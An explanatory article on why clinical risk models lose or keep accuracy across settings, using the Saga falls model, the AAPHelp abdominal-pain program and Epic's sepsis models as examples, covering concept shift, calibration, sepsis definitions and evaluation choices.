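A model can rank patients by risk more accurately after moving from acute to long-term care and still get the risks themselves wrong. This happened to the Saga Falls Risk Model 2, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of falling during a hospital stay. Tago, Katsuki and colleagues built it from the records of one acute hospital in Japan, where its AUROC was 0.787 (*New predictive models for falls among inpatients using public ADL scale*, 2020). Shimada, Hirata and colleagues applied it in three Japanese long-term care hospitals, where its AUROC was 0.889 (*Validation of a Fall Predictive Model for Inpatients*, 2025). But one of its eight inputs had the opposite effect in those hospitals, and the model badly underestimated the risk of the patients most likely to fall.

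### How the settings differ

Acute hospitals treat sudden illness and injury, and most of their patients leave within days. Long-term care includes nursing homes and, in Japan, hospitals for people who need continuing medical and nursing care. Many people in long-term care were frail before they arrived, so the same entry in a record can mean different things in each setting. A nursing-home resident with dementia may have been confused for years, whereas someone who becomes confused on an acute ward may have a new infection. If a model's only input is whether the patient is confused, moving it from one setting to the other causes concept shift.

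Staff in the two settings also record different data. An acute ward may take a patient's temperature and blood pressure several times a day, while US nursing homes complete a standard assessment, the Minimum Data Set, about every three months. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviewed 13 fall-prediction models. The hospital models relied mainly on health records and sensor measurements of how patients walk, while some long-term care models used Minimum Data Set records. Most of the 13 had no external validation, so they provide little evidence about how well models transfer between settings.

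Length of stay matters because many models predict whether something will happen before discharge. If a patient has a 0.35% chance of falling each day, the chance of at least one fall is about 3% over 9 days, 9% over 27 days and 47% over six months. In the acute hospital where Tago and colleagues built the Saga model, the median stay was 9 days and 4.6% of patients fell. In the long-term care hospitals, the median stay was 27 days and 11.8% fell. The share of patients who fell was about two and a half times as high in long-term care, but falls per 1,000 patient-days were only a quarter higher (4.4 compared with 3.5). Most of the difference in the share of patients who fell therefore came from longer stays.

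In practice, the daily risk changes, and so do its predictors. *Risk stratification for early and late falls in acute care settings* found that a history of falls was a risk factor for early falls, while being over 65 was a risk factor for late falls. Predictions can also become less accurate as the period lengthens. The model in *The risk of fall-related hospitalisations at entry into permanent residential aged care* had an AUROC of 0.71 for the first 90 days in an Australian care home and 0.64 for the first year. Some developers set the period explicitly. For example, the models in *Ensemble Machine Learning Models for Predicting Death in Post-Acute Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2026) predict death within 30 or 180 days of a patient's discharge from hospital to a nursing facility.

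Precautions against falls also differ between settings. In the acute hospital, staff had used movement sensors for 64% of the patients who fell, compared with a recorded 13% of those who didn't. A model trained there estimates the risk of falling with that hospital's precautions in place, and the same patient may be more likely to fall somewhere with fewer staff or sensors.

### An input that reversed

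The Saga model is a logistic regression with a starting value of −5.8563:

logit = −5.8563 + 0.0096 × age + points for the other inputs

These figures come from *Correction* (Tago, Katsuki and colleagues, 2022), which replaced a printed version that contained a mistake. The table lists the main points and the odds ratios, which are the factors by which each input multiplies the odds of a fall when the other inputs stay the same. Shimada and colleagues obtained the long-term care ratios by fitting a new regression with the same inputs to their own patients.

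| Input | Points | Odds ratio in the acute hospital | Odds ratio in long-term care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.5684 | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Emergency admission | 0.4418 | 1.6 | 0.34 |
| Has fallen before | 0.4362 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Takes sleeping pills | 0.3612 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Eats independently | 0.2352 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| House-bound | 1.8317 | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| Chair-bound | 1.9186 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Bed-bound | 1.7205 | 5.6 | 2.7 |

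The last three rows use an official Japanese scale of how confined a person's daily life is, and each compares one group with people who have no such restriction.

For example, an 86-year-old man who is chair-bound, eats independently, takes sleeping pills and has fallen before would have a risk of 18%. His age adds 0.83 to the starting value and the other inputs add 3.52, for a logit of −1.51. If he came in as an emergency, the logit would rise to −1.07 and the risk to 26%.

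In the long-term care hospitals, 7% of emergency patients fell, compared with 23% of patients whose admission was planned. If 18% were this man's true risk after a planned admission, an odds ratio of 0.34 would make his risk after an emergency admission about 7%. The formula would overstate that risk almost fourfold.

Shimada and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Many planned patients may have been transferred from other hospitals and stayed for a long time, which gave them more time to fall. Patients who fell had a median stay of 68 days, compared with 24 for the rest, and two-thirds of them had arrived with a referral letter, compared with 19% of the rest. The paper does not give lengths of stay for emergency and planned patients separately, so this remains a guess. "Emergency" may also have had a broader meaning in these hospitals, which put 72% of their patients in that category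 although only 8% arrived by ambulance.

### Good ranking, wrong risks

The model could still rank patients because the AUROC depends on the total score, and the other inputs outweighed the faulty one. Shimada and colleagues report percentages from which one can calculate each input's contribution to the gap in average score between patients who fell and those who didn't. The confinement scale added 0.50 points, sex 0.22, previous falls 0.15, sleeping pills 0.13 and eating 0.02, while emergency admission reduced the gap by 0.14. The gap was therefore 0.88 points before counting age.

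The reversed input therefore puts two patients in the wrong order only if they are otherwise fairly similar. A chair-bound patient with a planned admission still scores well above an emergency patient with no restriction, because being chair-bound adds more than four times as many points as an emergency admission. Being male, having fallen before and taking sleeping pills also predicted falls more strongly in long-term care, with much higher odds ratios than in the acute hospital, so high-scoring patients were even more likely to fall than low-scoring ones.

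The same change made the model's highest predicted risks too low. At a cut-off of −2.14, which corresponds to a risk of about 11%, the model flagged 78% of the patients who fell, and 40.6% of the patients it flagged fell. But these hospitals had no neurosurgery patients, and the formula can't give any other patient aged 100 or under a risk above about 28%. The model must therefore have underestimated the flagged patients' risk by at least 12 percentage points on average.

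Shimada and colleagues report that predicted and observed rates agreed, citing a shrinkage coefficient of 0.975, where 1 is ideal, but their own results at the cut-off contradict this. The error might not harm a hospital that used the model only to decide which patients to watch most closely, but a hospital that used the percentages to decide how many staff it needed would plan for too few falls.

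The 0.889 itself is also open to some doubt. The paper states that patients' history of falls came from incident and accident reports. Hospitals write such reports about falls on their own premises, so if any of them described a fall during the current stay, the model's inputs included information about the outcome it was predicting. In the long-term care data, 90% of the patients who fell had a recorded history of falls, compared with 28% in the data used to build the model. Patients in long-term care may well have fallen more often in the past, but the paper gives too little detail to tell how much of the difference this explains.

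### Did stable patients make prediction easier?

Shimada and colleagues attribute the good result to the stable condition of patients in long-term care. The model uses only information from admission, which stays accurate for longer if the patient's condition doesn't change. They cite research in which 86.8% of older people in long-term care who needed nursing help had the same level of function and cognitive impairment six months later. About 30% of older patients in acute hospitals lost some ability to look after themselves.

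They also use this idea to explain an earlier failure. In what they describe as an acute hospital with long-term care beds, the model had scored only 0.640, and they suggest that the patients' abilities changed during their stay. But the original study, Tago, Katsuki and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of a new predictive model for falls among inpatients*, describes this hospital as mainly providing chronic care. If so, the model should have done well there. Hirata, Katsuki and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Saga Fall Injury Risk Model*, describe the same hospital as providing both acute and chronic care, so its patients may have been a mixture. (The original study prints the AUROC as both 0.624 and 0.642. The second is probably right, because it lies in the middle of the confidence interval of 0.550 to 0.734.)

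Other evidence also fits the stability explanation poorly. The 86.8% figure comes from US nursing homes, while in the three Japanese hospitals half the patients left within 27 days, and nearly a quarter had no restriction on their daily life. If stability made falls easy to predict, models built for nursing homes should do well, but the rule in *Fall incidents in nursing home residents* scored only 0.603 when its developers tested it on a new group of residents. This comparison is rough because the rule predicts falls five days ahead and nursing-home residents may resemble one another more than hospital patients do.

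One result does support the explanation. Across the two hospitals in the 2022 study, the model's AUROC was 0.793 overall but 0.694 for patients who stayed at least 10 days. Tago and colleagues note that during a long stay a fever or dehydration may clear up, or a doctor may prescribe new sleeping pills, so they recommend reassessing patients. However, looking only at long stays also excludes many healthier patients. These patients are easy to rank below the others, so excluding them would lower the AUROC even if nobody's condition changed.

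Tago and colleagues suggest that the model did poorly at the chronic care hospital because cognitive impairment was more common there and emergency admission was defined differently. Cognitive impairment can't be the whole reason, because about 71% of patients in the three long-term care hospitals had some degree of it and the model ranked patients there well. The wide range of patients in those hospitals doesn't fully explain the good result there. Even if the model had ranked every unrestricted patient who didn't fall as lower risk than every patient who did, its AUROC for the remaining comparisons would still have been about 0.85.

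None of these studies tracked how patients' abilities changed, so stable abilities remain a reasonable but untested explanation. The difference between the hospitals is better supported, because the confidence interval for the three long-term care hospitals (0.861 to 0.916) is far above the one for the chronic care hospital, even though only 41 patients fell there. A hospital can't infer from the label "long-term care" that the Saga model will work on its patients.

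### Other scores, other cut-offs

Nurses also use simpler scores for such predictions. The Hendrich II Fall Risk Model adds up points for risk factors such as confusion, depression and dizziness. Hendrich, Bender and Nyhuis (2003), in *Validation of the Hendrich II Fall Risk Model*, reported a sensitivity of 74.9% and a specificity of 73.9%. Shimada and colleagues cite two later tests in older patients:

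| Where | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geriatric acute care unit, Italy | 0.72 | 86% | 43% |
| Chronic care hospitals, Germany | 0.64 | 75% | 47% |

Of every 100 patients who did not fall, the score would have flagged 57 in Italy and 53 in Germany, compared with 26 at the original specificity. The Italian unit provided acute care, so a move to long-term care can't explain its false alarms. Age may explain them better, since a score that counts confusion and dizziness will flag many patients on any ward where those problems are common. The lower AUROC in Germany could reflect the change of setting, but the two studies also differed in country and patients.

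There is much more evidence on the Braden scale, which nurses use to predict pressure injuries (bedsores). They rate the patient on six items, including mobility, moisture and nutrition. The total runs from 6 to 23, and a lower total means a higher risk. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of the braden scale for pressure injury risk assessment*, combined 60 studies of 49,326 people:

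| Setting | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wards | 0.83 | 71% | 87% |
| Intensive care | 0.83 | 83% | 59% |
| Acute care units | 0.72 | 68% | 74% |
| Long-term care | 0.77 | 84% | 58% |

The scale ranked patients somewhat less well in long-term care than in hospitals as a whole, where its AUROC was 0.82. But its performance varied more among hospital units than between hospitals and long-term care, so the division between acute and long-term care explains only part of the variation.

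The studies also used different cut-offs, from 10 to 20. The median was 18 in long-term care and 14 in intensive care, so a patient who scores 16 would count as high-risk in most of the long-term care studies but not in most of the intensive care ones. Picoito, Lapuente and colleagues (2023) write in *Risk assessment instruments for pressure ulcer in adults in critical situation* that the scale classes almost all intensive care patients as high-risk, which produces many false positives. Most of these patients can barely move, so an item on mobility does little to tell them apart. Huang and colleagues note that the scale also leaves out risk factors such as sedation and mechanical ventilation.

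Huang and colleagues suggest 18 as the best general cut-off but are unsure whether it suits every setting. They also found signs that studies with poor results had gone unpublished. Prevention can also make correct warnings look like false alarms, because fewer of the patients whom the scale flags develop injuries when nurses turn them regularly.

None of these tools is an AI system in the usual sense. The Braden scale is a checklist, and the Saga model is a formula with eight inputs. But an AI system can have the same problem, because it comes from the data. A neural network trained at the acute hospital would also have learned that emergency patients fall more often, since its training data could not have shown that the opposite holds in long-term care. Anyone can compare the Saga model's points for emergency admission with local records, but that check is much harder in a network with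 thousands of inputs.

Newer methods have not yet been shown to avoid the problem. *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence* (Hillier, Scandrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 systematic reviews covering 70 tools, 31 of them machine learning models. Reviews of the machine learning models reported high accuracy, but some of the figures came from the same data used to build the models.

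### From long-term care to acute patients

The usual example of this kind of shift is the reverse, a model trained on long-term care data that makes predictions for acutely ill patients. None of the studies above tested this, but researchers in Toronto have looked for shifts among hospital patients admitted from nursing homes.

A hypothetical example based on the Saga figures illustrates what could go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a fall model in the three long-term care hospitals, where emergency admission multiplies the odds of a fall by 0.34, and an acute hospital then uses it for the 86-year-old man. If the model correctly gives him an 18% risk after a planned admission, it will give him 7% after an emergency one, whereas the formula built on acute patients gives 26%. This calculation changes only one input, and a real model would differ in others too. But the error would be more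 dangerous than the one in the long-term care hospitals because it would make emergency patients look safer than they are, and 87% of the patients who fell in the acute hospital had come in as emergencies.

A model trained on stays of several weeks would tend to overestimate the risk for an acute patient who goes home after a few days. This could partly offset the underestimate for emergency patients but worsen the overestimate for planned patients. The average predicted risk might then look about right, even though the model was wrong in opposite directions for the two groups.

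## Why does the same model work in one acute hospital and fail in another?

A model that works in one acute hospital can do badly in another, even though both treat broadly the same illnesses. One reason is distributional shift, because the model may rely on a relationship that doesn't hold in the second hospital. Another is that in some hospitals, patients with the outcome are harder to tell from patients without it, so any model would score lower there. A published accuracy figure reflects both effects without separating them.

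### A program from Leeds in Copenhagen

In 1971 a team in Leeds, England, tested AAPHelp, a computer program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, on 304 patients at the city's General Infirmary. The program's most probable diagnosis was correct for 279 of them (91.8%), compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. In 1976 the team tried the program at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen, where its accuracy fell to 65%, according to a historical article quoted in *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*.

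The program applied Bayes' rule to the frequencies of diseases and symptoms among patients in Leeds. Some of the symptom frequencies were wrong for Copenhagen. Pancreatitis presented differently there, possibly because drinking habits were different. Danish patients also described their pain differently, so the same description could point to a different disease. Correcting for the prevalence of each disease would have fixed neither problem, because both change P(x | y), the probability of the symptoms given the disease.

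The hospitals also defined "acute abdomen" differently. The Copenhagen data included people with urinary stones or salpingitis (an infection of the fallopian tubes), whom the Leeds data left out. AAPHelp chose among seven diagnoses, so it was always wrong about patients who had some other disease. Leeds had eight such patients, and two more whose data doctors could not agree on. The program correctly diagnosed 94.9% of the other 294. If it had been equally accurate for the seven diagnoses in Copenhagen, about 31% of patients there would have needed some other disease for its overall accuracy to fall to 65%. The two extra conditions seem unlikely to account for so many patients, so differences in symptoms probably caused much of the drop.

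The Copenhagen test also led to early work on calibration. Its first author, Bjerregaard, co-wrote *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis* (Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard, 1978). The paper proposed statistical tests of whether diagnoses to which a program assigns a 90% probability are right nine times in ten, and illustrated them with data on abdominal pain. The tests check for overconfidence and for "size bias", in which a program diagnoses common diseases too often.

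Like AAPHelp, other decision tools for acute abdominal pain tended to be less accurate away from where they were developed. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) analysed 32 studies of such tools' accuracy. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. This ratio was 8.2 times as high in tests where the tool was developed as in tests at an independent centre. For example, a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a ratio of 81. Dividing that by 8.2 gives about 10, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 76%.

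The comparison is between different tools in different studies, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1 to 14.7. Developers' optimism may also account for some of it, since the ratio was three times as high when they evaluated their own tool. A tool can still be useful after it loses accuracy. A later British trial at several hospitals reported that doctors who used the Leeds program made better diagnoses and performed fewer unnecessary operations.

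### One formula at many hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, which the University of Michigan Hospital switched off in April 2020, has had more independent tests than most commercial models. Epic released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. This version is a logistic regression with fixed weights, so every hospital used the same formula.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold the researchers used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis and 180 produced an alert, but only about 22 had both. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

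Michigan might not have been typical, so researchers compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

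Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the separate results for these hospitals:

| Hospital | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
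| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |

Hospitals A and B account for most of the link between AUROC and sepsis rates. Among the other seven, AUROC has little relation to the sepsis rate. Hospital E has the third-highest rate and one of the better AUROCs, while hospital H has a middling rate and a poor AUROC. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of sepsis rates, cancer and other illnesses, which tend to occur together.

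Patel and colleagues combined these results with two from Michigan and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65. They estimated heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences and not from chance, at 99.7%. Each result is based on tens of thousands of encounters, which leaves little room for chance, so even modest differences would give a figure near 100%. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 is a better guide to how much hospitals differ. All 11 results come from one network and one university hospital, so the pool is narrow.

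### Why sicker patients lower the score

A higher sepsis rate cannot lower the AUROC by itself if patients with and without sepsis each keep the same mix of scores. For the AUROC to fall, the two groups' scores must become more alike.

Two invented hospitals show how. Each has a model that gives every patient exactly the right risk:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk patients | 90% of patients, with a risk of 1% | 50% of patients, with a risk of 3% |
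| Higher-risk patients | 10% of patients, with a risk of 30% | 50% of patients, with a risk of 9% |
| Overall sepsis rate | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Neither model makes an avoidable error, but the second scores about as badly as Epic's did at Michigan because its patients differ less in risk and are therefore harder to rank. A developer could improve on it only by adding inputs that reveal further differences between those patients.

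Evidence from real hospitals fits this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's model at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency department patients range from people with sprained ankles to people in septic shock, whereas nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal vital signs.

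The mix of visits had an even larger effect. Over whole visits the AUROC was 0.89, but among patients admitted from the emergency department it was 0.75. About 68% of all patients had gone home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to rank below the septic patients. A hospital that counts such visits will therefore report a better score than one that counts only admissions, even if both use the same model on the same people.

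Inputs that are informative in one ward can also be uninformative in another. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in a hospital's emergency department, compared with 37.7% in its intensive care unit. White blood cell counts and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, did not distinguish septic patients from others in some departments. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine departments. These percentages also depend on how many patients each department has, so they don't measure the change precisely. The study's machine learning models held up better than scores with fixed rules, probably because they could use other inputs when one became uninformative.

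### Local training narrowed the gap

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. If patients in some hospitals are harder to rank, local training should raise the model's scores, but they should still differ between hospitals.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. All four had trained the model locally before they switched it on. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

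| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold on a scale from 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the system. Version 2 did better in every system, and the gap between the best and worst systems fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Wong and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from local training, because version 2 also had a new method and new inputs, and no system ran it without local training.

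Differences between the hospitals' patients may explain the remaining variation. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large referral hospitals, where more sepsis began after admission. These cases are more complicated and harder to predict. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less, so their data included many people who were never very ill.

Hospitals also differed in how soon they had blood results. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If the excluded patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan, instead of 60% at both. Some of these patients may not have needed an alert, since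 they were septic within an hour, but retraining the model would not make blood results available any sooner.

Another limit is that Epic decides which inputs the model can use. Staff at Mass General Brigham matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters, but Epic had fixed the inputs and the design. Local training can change how much weight the model gives to a fever, for example, but it probably can't make up for information that matters at one hospital and isn't among the inputs.

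A hospital should not copy another's alert threshold, because the same score can catch different shares of sepsis cases at each. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to raise alerts at a score of 14, whereas Emory could set its threshold at 37. These scores are not percentages, and a threshold of 37 at Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of cases. The causes of low positive predictive value also differed between hospitals. The model ranked patients by risk most accurately at MetroHealth, but four out of five alerts there were false because sepsis was so rare. If MetroHealth had Michigan's sepsis rate after exclusions (4.1%), about 39% of its alerts would be correct, by the prevalence calculation given earlier.

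Tufts Medicine, another Boston-area system, tested version 2 without local training. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.86 for 31,951 hospital visits, within the range of the four locally trained systems. Local training may therefore explain less of the model's success than one might expect, but the comparison is rough because Tufts had different patients and its researchers measured organ failure with a simpler score.

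### Disagreements about what sepsis is

Part of the variation between published results has nothing to do with patients. Sepsis has no single test, so researchers identify it from combinations of laboratory values, vital signs and treatments. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same predictions for the same 198,494 encounters:

| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
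|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The gap of 0.09 between the last two is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. Someone comparing a hospital that used SEP-1 with one that used the surveillance definition could easily mistake the difference for distributional shift.

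The model was trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, but it ranked patients most accurately when sepsis was defined by SEP-1. SEP-1 requires a failing organ and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fever or a fast heart rate. The model's inputs include vital signs, so patients who met SEP-1 were probably easier to recognise. Precision was highest for Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition than any other.

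Differing definitions of sepsis also make version 1 harder to judge. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition based on billing codes. Dutta and colleagues cite another evaluation of version 1 that also used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. Michigan's evaluation used a definition close to SEP-1 and found 0.63. The two evaluations covered different hospitals, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

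### One score per patient or one every 15 minutes

Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and researchers must decide how to turn hundreds of scores into one result. Most evaluations take a patient's highest score. Tuttle and colleagues did this first, and then judged the scores hour by hour according to whether sepsis began within the next eight hours:

| | By patient | By prediction |
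|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The model and the patients were the same, so the difference comes from the method of analysis. For patients with sepsis, the first analysis took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignored any earlier false alarms. For patients without sepsis, it took the highest score of the whole stay. Half of those stays lasted less than 4.7 hours, which gave the model few chances to raise a false alarm.

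Comparing patients by their maximum score favors those with more scores, even if the model produces random numbers. A septic patient with a full eight hours of predictions has 32 scores, and a patient who goes home after 4.7 hours has about 19. If every score were an independent random number, the septic patient would have the higher maximum 32 times out of 51, or 63% of the time. Real scores change slowly, so the actual advantage is smaller, and non-septic patients with long stays reduce it further. Still, a model with no predictive ability would not necessarily have an AUROC of 0.5 when patients are compared by maximum score.

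Other researchers found a smaller drop. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for predictions eight hours ahead, and Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.85 for twelve hours ahead. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, did not raise the model's score. This method and the lack of local training probably explain part of the gap.

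The better method depends on how the hospital uses the alert. The result by patient is the relevant one if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, but the result by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences if the alert calls them to the bed. In the four health systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 for each case that began at any later point in the stay.

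Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, which greatly reduced the number of alerts in a simulation. But when Tuttle and colleagues muted the model for eight hours after each alert, its AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm earlier, and muting the model after that alarm can silence the true one.

### Predictions that follow the doctor

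A sepsis model can score well by relying on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Version 1, for example, used antibiotics as an input. Dutta and colleagues cite a Michigan study in which Version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The model therefore seems to have added little to what doctors already knew about these patients.

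This weakness would make the model less useful even at the hospital where Epic built it, so it is not distributional shift. It can lead to shift if a second hospital starts treatment later or gives antibiotics more freely, because the same input then carries different information. A test that includes predictions made after treatment would hide the weakness and might lead researchers to attribute the shift to differences in patients.

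Version 2 does better. In the four health systems, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests the restriction changed which patients were compared, so the drop may overstate how much the model relies on doctors' suspicions.

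A model can also influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a false alarm can be recorded as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues raise this concern. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the four systems adopted version 2, so the effect was probably small, but the systems had already used version 1 alerts for years. At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, clinicians could not see the scores, so the problem could not occur there.

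### How far to trust the vendor's figures

A developer's own figures can be too high without any shift. A model fits some accidental patterns in its training cases, which is called overfitting, and if the test does not remove this advantage, the score will drop at every new hospital, including one with identical patients. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's figures with independent results for several models:

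| Model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled independent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figures were higher than the independent ones in every row, but only slightly for the deterioration model. The largest gaps may be partly due to differences in the patients tested. Two of the three independent tests of the end-of-life model covered only people with cancer, and the model scored 0.71 and 0.73 in those tests. It scored 0.82 in the third, which covered adults aged 65 or over.

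For version 2 of the sepsis model, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and independent researchers found 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's figures therefore seem accurate, at least when hospitals use the same definition of sepsis and measure performance per patient. But a hospital can't use them to predict where in that range its own AUROC will fall.

### Good transfers and bad ones

Some models have moved between hospitals with little sign of trouble. In a 2025 validation that Wong and colleagues cite, for example, researchers tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model, at Summa Health, a community health system in north-east Ohio. They used about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments, two of which were not attached to a hospital. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 in all four.

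That is a strong result for a model from a large university hospital. But it comes from emergency departments, where Epic's model also did best, and covers only the first 36 hours of each visit. It doesn't show how well Sepsis Watch would work for patients who become septic in their second week on a cancer ward.

Using intensive care records from 179 US hospitals, researchers trained models on one hospital's patients to predict death and tested them at another hospital. Half of the AUROCs lay between 0.78 and 0.83, so most models still ranked patients fairly well. Calibration worsened more. The predicted risks were typically too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. When the researchers pooled hospitals by region and moved models from one region to another, the gap in accuracy nearly closed. Pooling gives a model more patients to learn from and makes it harder for the model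 to rely on one hospital's practices, but the result doesn't show which mattered more.

Even with pooling, the models still missed deaths more often in some racial groups than in others. A hospital that looked only at the overall AUROC would not have seen this disparity and would have concluded that the regional model transferred well.

Three hospitals each used models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. The models shared a design, but each hospital had trained its own on local records. In daily use at the hospitals that trained them, the models had an average AUROC of 0.94. When researchers exchanged the models between hospitals, the average fell to 0.86.

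This experiment isolates the effect of shift better than the studies of Epic's model do. Those studies mostly apply one model to different patients, so a low score can mean that the patients are hard to rank. This experiment tests both a local model and an imported one on each hospital's patients, so hard-to-rank patients can't explain the drop. Differences in coding between hospitals might explain it, since the outcomes came from discharge diagnoses and a local model can learn its own hospital's coding habits. Even so, an AUROC of 0.86 is higher than version 1 of Epic's model achieved at any of the sites discussed above, so a model that loses a lot of performance in a transfer can still rank patients better than a model that was weaker to begin with.

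### The same hospital, some years later

Conditions can also change within a hospital that already uses a model. Dutta and colleagues cite a study of alerts from version 1 at 24 US hospitals when Covid-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from about 9% in the three weeks before each hospital's first Covid-19 case to about 21% in the three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients.

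A count of alerts doesn't show how many were wrong. Some of the extra alerts were probably correct, because hospitals had postponed routine operations, which left patients who were sicker on average, and severe Covid-19 can cause sepsis. Either way, within a few weeks nurses had more than twice as many alerts to answer per patient.

Most drift is slower. Researchers used regression and machine learning methods to build seven models that predicted acute kidney injury, based on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, and tested them on the next nine years of patients. The models continued to rank patients well, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have seen no change over that time. But all of them came to overestimate the risk, largely because kidney injury became less common. The error kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in a neural network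 and a random forest (an average of many decision trees).

Prevalence shift can explain much of that overestimation but not the difference between methods, because a lower rate of kidney injury affects them all. The researchers linked that difference to concept shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Other causes are easier to overlook, such as the changes in laboratory testing that affected hospital data in Toronto.

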